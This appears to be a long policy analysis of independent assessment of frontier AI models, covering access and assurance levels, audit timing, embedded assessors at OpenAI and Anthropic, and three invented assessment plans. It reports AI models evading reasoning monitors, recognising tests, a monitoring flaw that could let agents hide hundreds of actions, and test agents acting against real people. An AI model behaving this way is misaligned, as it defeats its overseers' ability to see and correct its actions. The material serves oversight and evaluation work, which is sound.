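A developer that gives outsiders access to a valuable model may lose control of it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues use this case to illustrate accidental exposure, one of seven security risks in their report. The others include model theft, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

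The LLaMA leak is a good reason not to hand out weights, but a weaker reason to refuse all deep access. With structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and assessors use selected grey-box or white-box tools through an API. Most of the report's other examples don't involve assessors either. For instance, a chatbot supplier lost customers' credentials, and a contractor left a folder open. But companies disclose few incidents and few assessors have had deep access, so these examples don't show that assessors are safe. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the report.

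Even black-box access, the lowest level (AL1), carries risks. It can include a helpful-only model, and someone who steals an assessor's login for that model can do whatever the assessor could with it. Researchers have also used log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's internal design. A developer should therefore decide on security separately for each type of access it grants, rather than assume that AL1 is harmless.

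Most of the proposed remedies are already used in other industries. A developer can issue accounts that expire automatically, record what each person does, and show the most sensitive documents only on its own premises. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends several layers of defence, including against insiders. Non-disclosure agreements deter deliberate leaks but don't prevent the use of stolen passwords.

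If everything stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to watch the tests and train on them later. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust if the assessor has no privacy. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data from the machine's owner, could protect both sides. As of January 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI had tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in use. Until enclaves work for frontier models, assessors can keep some tasks private and compare the model's scores on these with its scores on the tasks the developer may have seen.

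Staff time is harder to save, because someone at the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions and check what outsiders may see, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this work and using standard terms, so that staff don't negotiate each contract from scratch. They add that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the burden. This is a weak argument for deeper access, since companies may volunteer because current assessments are short and shallow.

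A long test can also delay a release, or miss changes made while it runs. For Claude Mythos Preview, there were about 30 business days between wide internal use and the public announcement. A 20-day assessment starting on the first day would have left about ten days for repairs, but it would have tested an early version. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't propose a specific remedy. The simplest remedy is to split the time, with perhaps 15 days on an early version and five on the release candidate. Assessors can do the slow work of building and debugging tests on the early version, then rerun them on the release candidate.

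### How far to trust conclusions about a whole company

An assessment can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company that built it. An excellent test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would have revealed nothing about the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face a month later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which grade how much confidence an audit gives in a company's safety and security:

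| Level | Typical length | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some documents, and the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box tests, staff interviews, decision records, and repeats of internal tests | Problems in systems they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
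| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and check that the model they tested is the one the company deployed. At AAL-4, they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. This level is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

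Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. The costs are loose estimates, and several contributors work for organisations that could be paid to do such audits.

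An access level (AL) describes what assessors receive for one evaluation, while an assurance level (AAL) describes how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions. The technical terms also differ, since AAL-1 includes raw scores for each possible next piece of text under black-box access, which Charnock and colleagues classify as grey-box.

Assessors can't repeat a months-long audit for every release. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and security once or twice a year, because these change more slowly than its models, and adding shorter reviews after a release or an incident. Assessors of a new model could then rely on the latest company audit for facts that change slowly and spend their few weeks on what has changed.

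### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. It also requires assessors to disclose possible conflicts of interest and prohibits payment that depends on the results.

SecureBio helped write the standard, and its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for one without filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls its conclusions. Developers may see a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it looks bad. If SecureBio believes its access was insufficient,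 it says so publicly.

The standard is more useful for independence than for depth. As Charnock and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so how much access is enough is still debatable. An assessor that had too little access can meet the disclosure rule by saying so, even if it learned very little. That disclosure still helps readers and gives the developer some reason to offer more access next time.

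### Matching depth to the question

Before they agree on access, the developer and the assessor should write down the conclusion they want to be able to support. They can then ask what could make it wrong, and choose the least access, information and time that would reveal the error. This keeps the security risk down without starving the assessment. The table gives reasonable starting points, although nobody has tested these combinations against one another:

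| Question | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a minor update made anything worse? | Black-box access to both versions | What changed, and earlier results | One to two weeks |
| Can the model do a particular dangerous task? | Helpful-only version and raw reasoning | System prompt and the best known tools | A week may be enough for a yes |
| Is the model probably unable to do it? | The same, plus fine-tuning and log-probabilities | The developer's elicitation methods and results | At least 20 business days |
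| Do the safeguards hold? | The full product, with layers that can be switched off separately | Design, rules and known weaknesses | Several rounds over weeks or months |
| Does the model behave well only because it recognises tests? | Several checkpoints, and activations if possible | Training data and a log of changes | More than 20 business days, with no guarantee of an answer |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | More than one system | Decision records and staff interviews | Months |

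If the developer refuses something on the list, the assessor should narrow the conclusion, not just add a general caution to it. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is fair when the missing item could easily hide a problem, but auditors can infer very little from a refusal to share weights with a small organisation that has poor security.

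Readers can use the same approach to spot an assessment too shallow for its claims. A report that says a model "cannot" do something should describe tests without refusals or filters, and show that more effort had stopped raising the score. If a report mentions fine-tuning access but gives no results from a fine-tuned model, the assessors may not have had time to use that access. These points are hard to check if the report leaves out the model version or the testing dates.

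In one sample conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the auditors state that they had three weeks and API access, and claim only that they found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. If a developer announces a finding like that as confirmation by outside experts that the model is safe, readers should rely on the assessor's wording instead.

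## Who sets the dates: developers, governments or the assessors

Most outside assessments of frontier models happen when the developer asks for them, and companies promise little more than that in their safety frameworks. Anthropic provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company could therefore keep its promise without ever commissioning an outside assessment, if it never judged one appropriate.

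A legislature can take away some of this choice by writing a date into law. A developer can also give some of it up by agreeing in advance to be assessed on a fixed schedule, when a specified event occurs, or when the assessors choose. Charnock and colleagues compare these options in their paper on embedded assessment, and most of the comparison applies to other kinds of assessment too.

### Five ways to choose a date

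| Method | Best case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | Both sides try a new kind of assessment without committing to repeat it | The developer invites assessors only when it expects good results |
| Fixed intervals | Assessors return and check that old faults are still fixed | A model comes into use between two reviews, or staff tidy up before the date |
| Agreed triggers | Scarce assessors arrive just after the risk has changed | Only the developer can see the trigger, or it comes after the harm |
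| Unannounced visits | Assessors see how staff work on an ordinary day | Vetting and access take so long that the visit is no longer a surprise |
| Continuous presence | Assessors follow a problem from discovery to repair | They have too few people, or grow too close to the company |

Letting the developer set the date makes it easy to try new kinds of assessment. METR's first embedded assessment, for example, was a one-off arrangement with Anthropic, with only a tentative plan for a second. But a developer can also delay an outside assessment whenever it expects bad news.

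Suppose 30% of a developer's models have a serious flaw, and its own tests catch 60% of the flawed models and never raise a false alarm. If the developer invites outside assessors only when its own tests find nothing, they will see 82% of its models, and about 15% of those will be flawed. Readers who judged the developer by its outside assessments would think a serious flaw about half as likely as it is. The assessments would still be useful, because any serious flaw the assessors found would be one the developer had missed.

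Nobody has shown that any developer picks its dates this way. But even an honest developer plans around a launch, and that can leave assessors too little time to deal with problems. UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 because of a configuration error, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for them. An assessor with some say over the timetable could have insisted on a working version and a few more days.

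Fixed intervals remove the temptation to wait for good news, but models don't arrive on a regular schedule. Claude Mythos Preview spent six weeks in internal use before Anthropic announced it. If reviewers visit briefly every 13 weeks, on a schedule unrelated to the company's training plans, a visit has a 46% chance (6/13) of falling within such a six-week period. With one visit a year, the chance is 12%.

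Unannounced visits are common in other fields, including nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. But completely random visits take longer on average to follow a new fault than equally frequent visits at regular intervals. If a fault appears at a random moment and reviewers come every 13 weeks, the next review comes 6.5 weeks later on average. If visits are completely random and average one every 13 weeks, the next review comes 13 weeks later on average. This is because the gaps between random visits vary, and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

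Random visits find accidental faults more slowly than the same number of scheduled visits, but they work better when staff would hide something if they knew a visit was coming. Charnock and colleagues note that surprise adds little if what is being assessed is hard to manipulate in advance. A developer could easily tidy up its documents in a week, but it would struggle to retrain a model.

Triggers can save a lot of effort because assessors come only when something has changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest events such as a large gain in capability, new tools or permissions for agents, a change to monitoring, or a serious incident. But the developer has to notice the event and report it. Two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff let a cyber test continue after an alert, so an agreement to call assessors after any "serious incident" would probably not have led them to call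 anyone that day. A trigger that leaves less to judgement, such as any new internet access for agents, would be harder to overlook.

With continuous presence, nobody has to choose a date for the whole assessment. The assessors decide what to examine each week and can turn to a new model as soon as they hear of it. Assessors who make unannounced visits also choose their own dates, but they see nothing between visits. Continuous presence avoids those gaps but requires the most work from everyone's staff.

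### What governments have fixed so far

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals most directly with whether outsiders must take part. Companies that sign it agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. The Code allows exceptions, so signing doesn't guarantee that outsiders will test every model, and people can disagree about who is adequately qualified. Its guideline of at least 20 business days is about how long an evaluation lasts, not when it happens.

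Illinois set a fixed interval in its law SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its requirements. One requirement is to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

Timing matters less for an annual compliance audit than for an annual model test. An auditor who arrives after a particular model's six weeks of internal use can still look back through the year's records. But the auditor may struggle to find a breach if the company's framework promises outside testing only "as appropriate". The audit will be most useful if the framework names dates or events that the auditor can check.

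California's SB 53 also ties reporting to the calendar. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require outside review of these summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out that the quarterly public reports they want from embedded assessors would match the law's three-month schedule.

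The US government has a narrower, voluntary scheme. Executive order 14409, from June 2026, directs national-security agencies to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government then asks participating developers to give it access for up to 30 days before the model first goes to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

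The 30 days count back from the first release to partners, which is better than counting from the public launch but still doesn't cover internal use. Mythos Preview came out before the order, but its dates show how the window would work. Anthropic announced the model for a small group of partners on April 7, so government testing could have begun on March 8, which was 12 days after Anthropic's staff began to use an early version widely. The testers would have had about 21 business days, close to the EU's figure.

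The order has no public definition of a covered model, so an outside assessor can't tell from public documents which models will qualify and can't plan its own work around the government's. The director of the National Security Agency has authority to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do cybersecurity work in secure facilities, act as assessors between the developers and the agencies. The extra time this would take would have to fit within the 30 days.

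Neither the Illinois audit nor the federal window brings in outside assessors before a developer's own staff start using a model, so assessors still need the developer's invitation to examine it that early.

### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors can examine both a company's models and the systems it uses to run and monitor them. Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first case. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents.

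METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI twice that summer. In one exercise, from July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring of its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their devices stayed on the premises.

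The other was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers at first had two days on site, and that two more invitations brought the total to six. Charnock and colleagues add that the team needed the extra visits to clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of its report. This need would have been hard to predict at the start, and the team could come back only because OpenAI agreed.

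Both monitoring exercises, at Anthropic and at OpenAI, found weaknesses the developers hadn't known about. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on October 22, ten weeks after the exercise ended. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, so readers learned about a version that was at least three months old. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the assessment. A permanent team could have tested the fixes and described the current system.

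In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such a team, promising outside reviewers ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops, and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR employee-level access, and security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag were discussing a team of six. If the access is as continuous as Amodei promised, METR can choose when to examine a model.

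### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

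Apollo Research has the largest announced role. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the systems that control them. It will look for this in training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The pilot is close to the training-run assessment Apollo proposed earlier.

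METR will start with a single training run, OpenAI's largest use of reinforcement learning so far. METR will search for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. The two also plan a broader assessment of monitoring but haven't settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work on the training run is less extensive than METR proposed.

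Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment on site at OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw reasoning and many transcripts. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with access to information on how test results affect release decisions.

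Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. Its researchers will use interpretability tools to watch training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That may well make the models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. But it is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, so people shouldn't count it as a check on the company.

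The agreements give the assessors some freedom within dates and limits that OpenAI helped to set. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can see training data, code and intermediate versions only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. If a tendency began to develop before the agreed period, Apollo might observe it but be unable to trace its cause.

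### Who can hold back a finding

Assessors who choose their own dates still can't inform the public if the developer controls what they publish. The terms have varied a lot:

| Assessment | People and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | The wider report that includes it needed no company's approval, but doesn't mark every omission |
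| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Two people, three weeks | A broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the assessors couldn't disclose the redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July–August | Three people, six days | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except an agreed account of the scope and terms |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
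| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The two November agreements are better than the summer's monitoring exercise because they let Apollo and Transluce say whether redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain which questions it couldn't assess. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

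The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found something similar in December, the committee would find out, but not the public. A developer might reasonably want to keep an unreleased model's abilities secret, but it has less reason to hide whether its safety tests worked.

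Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also keep a true and important remark out of the report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

A developer may also want time to fix a weakness before anyone describes it in public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for this in September. Waiting is reasonable when attackers could use the flaw, and security researchers routinely do so. The delay needs a time limit, however, or a slow repair can hold up a report indefinitely. There is little reason to delay a finding that would not help an attacker, such as evidence that staff ignored an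 alert.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved, and it must involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches its team.

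These limits affect timing too. An assessor who reads internal messages may learn about a worrying training run on the day staff begin to discuss it, while one who relies on approved contacts has to wait until somebody decides to mention it.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The first point is true, but Altman's pledge itself set a fairly clear standard. The blogger Zvi is glad the work is happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that the work doesn't meet the pledge. He adds that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

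Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired go further and regard the programme as a retreat from what Altman promised. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. They have an obvious grievance, and the public can't judge whether their dismissal was justified. But the remaining staff know about the firings, and some may now tell assessors less, even in conversations OpenAI has approved.

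### The case for staying, and the objections

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, think continuous assessment is probably already warranted. Developers keep changing their models, tools and monitoring, so a finding can be out of date within months. Assessors who stay don't have to negotiate access and learn the systems again each time. They also recommend that a senior employee be accountable for the company's response to the assessors, and that serious concerns go to the board if that response is inadequate.

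The most practical objection is that there aren't enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects a team with employee-level access to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports him. The three researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong or hard to understand.

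Charnock and colleagues accept that there are too few assessors, and suggest repeated visits of flexible length until there are more. Such visits may achieve more than their paper implies. Suppose a team of six splits each 13-week quarter between two developers, spending six weeks at each. If a model's internal stage also lasts six weeks and starts at a random time, the team will be present for some of it in 12 cases out of 13, and for at least two weeks in 8 out of 13. One team could therefore cover two companies reasonably well rather than one completely.

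The calculation is generous to occasional visits, because it assumes that the team can start work on its first day back and that the developer doesn't schedule sensitive work for the weeks the team is away. Continuous presence is more valuable where either assumption is clearly false. Occasional visits should be enough for a company's governance, which changes slowly.

Independence is harder to protect. Assessors who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to see things as the company does. Rotating assessors and having off-site colleagues review their findings would help, but both require more of the same scarce staff, and rotation loses the familiarity with the company's systems that makes continuous assessment useful. A cooling-off period before assessors can take a job with the developer would take less staff time, and the protocols OpenAI published with its agreements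 include one.

Critics of the November agreements worry mostly about the developer's control over the assessment. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors investigate. Transluce's terms let OpenAI approve Transluce's embedded staff and decide on requests for further access. Screening for security and conflicts of interest is sensible, but the same power could be used to keep out a reviewer who asks awkward questions. Rotation wouldn't prevent that, so the developer would have to accept narrow grounds for refusal and state its reason each time.

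Money is currently less of a problem than one might expect. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens. Transluce isn't taking payment either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire is in the most awkward position. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

Refusing fees doesn't remove an assessor's dependence on the developer. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 involved a partnership with the company. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. For closed models, METR has needed the developer's cooperation every time, and a harsh report could make the developer less likely to invite it back. Unpaid work also depends on donors, who may not want to fund permanent teams of assessors at several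 wealthy companies. Public money would help with both problems. The federally funded research centres already receive it, and their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess.

Developers worry most about protecting their secrets, and CNA reports that they fear assessors could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work can be safer than remote access, because the data stays on the company's devices and staff can supervise visitors. They also suggest barring assessors from joining a competitor for a period, just as some US bank examiners can't work for a bank they have recently supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an assessor might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an ordinary employee, who may be free to change jobs.

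Legal exposure is a better reason for caution. A court can order a company to hand over documents that an outsider wrote about it, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. A company that lets assessors in may therefore create evidence against itself that it could have avoided by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk. Some may refuse to, as long as outside assessment is voluntary.

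The comparison with other industries is weakest on who sets the dates. US regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and have a continuous presence at the largest banks. Their staff are there by law, and a bank can't ask them to leave after a bad report. An AI developer can let an assessor's agreement expire, or offer six weeks of access after having spoken of employee-like access.

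Until a law changes that, outsiders can at least track what developers refuse. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every embedded assessor should do the same, and include the date of each request. If OpenAI grants a request only three weeks into a six-week assessment, it has partly refused it, and outsiders couldn't tell without the dates.

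## Three worked assessment plans, and how to judge a finished one

To bring in outside assessors in time, a developer has to turn this advice into a calendar. The three models below and the numbers in their plans are invented. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Charnock and colleagues give a week-by-week schedule, so the weeks are estimates based on how long real assessments have taken. Each calendar counts back from first exposure, the day the model can first affect anyone or anything outside a closed test.

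### Alder, a minor update

Alder is a small update to a chatbot that outsiders assessed in depth before its release four months ago. It is far from every capability threshold, keeps the old filters and will go to the same customers. Staff and customers will start using it on the same day.

To decide whether to release Alder that day or hold it for a fuller assessment, the developer mainly needs to know whether the update made anything worse. Automated tests are mature enough for this because they only have to compare two versions. They would be much weaker evidence that Alder is safe in absolute terms.

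Comparing the versions task by task makes a small change easier to detect. Suppose the old version solves 160 of 400 cyber tasks (40%) and Alder solves 176 (44%). If staff treat these as two separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gain of 4 could easily be noise. But both versions attempt the same tasks. If Alder solves 30 that the old version fails, and fails 14 that the old version solves, the margin is 1.96 × √(30 + 14 − 16²/400) / 400, or about 3 points, so the gain is probably real.

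A real gain of 4 points shouldn't stop the release of a model this far from a threshold. The developer should hold Alder back if a score passes an alarm level that both sides agreed on in advance, or if an old jailbreak starts working again.

The outside assessor's job here is to confirm the developer's results. It repeats a sample of the developer's tests and tries old jailbreaks on the new version. It needs AL1's black-box access to both versions and a list of what changed. Ten business days should be enough, but that is half of what AL1 specifies, so the developer shouldn't call the assessment AL1. A developer that has signed the EU's code also needs a good reason for going below the 20-day guideline.

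The plan takes five weeks. In the first week, the developer and the assessor agree on the tests and the alarm levels. In the second week, the developer tests both versions, running the old one twice to see how much its scores vary by chance. The assessor works during the third and fourth weeks, which leaves one week to fix a problem or postpone the release.

New tools, a new group of users or an option to fine-tune Alder would require a new assessment, and a long series of small updates should too. If each of five updates adds 4 points, the last one scores 20 points higher than the model that outsiders assessed in depth, even though no update looked alarming compared with the one before. The developer should compare every update with that model as well as with the previous version.

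### Birch, near a cyber threshold and with a new filter

Birch is close to the threshold at which its developer's rules require stronger cyber safeguards. The developer has designed a new filter for Birch and wants to offer the model to the public. Until the release, staff will use Birch only on a closed network. The developer can release it to everyone with the filter in place, limit advanced cyber work to vetted users, or postpone the release.

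The best available capability test is probably a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. Success on a good range is strong evidence, but ranges quickly become too easy for new models. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network with no intentionally planted route to compromise. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

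AISI calls the result a minimum for what the two models can do, since a bigger budget or a better scaffold might take them further. But Zero Energy was easier than many real targets. It was small, with no human defenders, cloud services or real users, and some Windows protections were switched off because they worked badly in the simulation. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

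The developer should treat Birch as over the threshold if it solved a range like this, and would still need the filter if it failed.

People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to test Birch's abilities. The developer will use the filter whatever the results on the range, so the assessors could skip the range and spend the extra two weeks attacking the filter. But the developer still has to decide how widely to release Birch. A filter that stops most attacks might be adequate for a model that barely reaches the threshold, but not for one that can take over a hardened network by itself. The range results would also give the developer a baseline for the next model.

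The better choice depends on whether a suitable range already exists. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so a dozen runs would cost only about $2,000. If an assessor already has a range that Birch's predecessor couldn't solve, the test is cheap and worth two weeks. If someone would have to build one, it probably wouldn't be ready before the release, and the assessors should go straight to the filter. The calendar assumes that a range exists:

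| Weeks before public release | Work |
|---|---|
| 16–15 | Outsiders review the filter's design and the planned tests, and the developer books the assessors |
| 12 | Security staff try to break out of the test environment |
| 11–10 | Assessors run Birch on the range with its safeguards off |
| 9–6 | Assessors attack the prototype filter, the developer repairs it, and they attack again |
| 5–4 | The same team and a second, new team attack the release candidate |
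| 3–2 | The developer repairs what they found |
| 1 | Assessors check the repairs on the final version, and the developer decides |

Most of this work is robustness testing. The assessors need AL2 access, including the ability to fine-tune Birch and see the filter's responses, as well as a way to switch off each safeguard separately.

The developer should book a second organisation in case the first becomes unavailable. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to improve its security after its agents acted against real people during a cyber test. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer relying on AISI alone for a September launch might have had to delay the launch or accept a weaker assessment.

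Before the attacks begin, the developer also has to state which findings would change its release plan. In this plan, it limits advanced cyber work to vetted users if either team finds a universal jailbreak in the release candidate with less than 80 hours of expert work and without being detected by the monitoring. The 80-hour threshold is arbitrary, but any number written down in advance is harder to explain away than a general promise to consider the findings. If the assessors can't confirm the repairs in the last week, the developer delays the release.

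Companies can survive a delay like that. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

After release, the developer will probably want to narrow the filter, because new filters tend to block honest users. The assessors should return if any change lets through a category of requests the filter used to block, if Birch gets new tools, if someone else reports a universal jailbreak, or if a scaffold clearly raises Birch's score on the range.

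### Cedar, an agent used only inside the company

Cedar has passed its developer's threshold for automated AI research. The company won't release it, but staff want to use it as an agent that can edit shared code, start training runs and work overnight without supervision. Exposure begins when Cedar first gets tools on the company's network.

The developer has to decide which permissions Cedar gets and which tasks it may do unattended. Another capability test would add little, since Cedar is already past the threshold and the available tests don't measure its abilities well. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

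Tests of how Cedar would choose to behave are hard to trust too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Tests of the monitoring system are more mature, because assessors can stage forbidden actions and count how many the monitor misses. If the monitor catches all 60 staged actions, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5% by the rule of three. At that rate, it would miss one in every 20 forbidden actions on average. The true rate could be higher, because people chose the 60 actions and Cedar might try different ones. Cedar's first permissions should therefore cover only actions that staff can undo.

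One group of assessors tests robustness by attacking the monitoring and containment, and another does a holistic review of the developer's argument that the permissions are safe. They need AL3's internal reports. They also need access to the company's code, logs and staff, which goes beyond access to a model.

METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI is a useful guide to how long this takes. Two researchers found several weaknesses in three weeks, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their summary. Cedar's calendar sets aside a week for that:

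| Weeks before Cedar gets tools on the network | Work |
|---|---|
| 10–9 | Reviewers read the safety argument, and the on-site assessors study the code and past incidents |
| 8–6 | Two assessors on site attack the monitoring and containment, using Cedar's predecessor |
| 5–3 | The developer repairs the weaknesses |
| 2 | The same assessors verify the repairs and trigger an alert without warning |
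| 1 | Cedar does a few tasks on an isolated copy of the network, and someone watches each one |

The assessors don't need Cedar itself until the last week, so they can do most of the assessment before its training is finished. However, the predecessor may be too limited to find an escape that Cedar would find. Testing Cedar in the final week reduces that risk but can't remove it.

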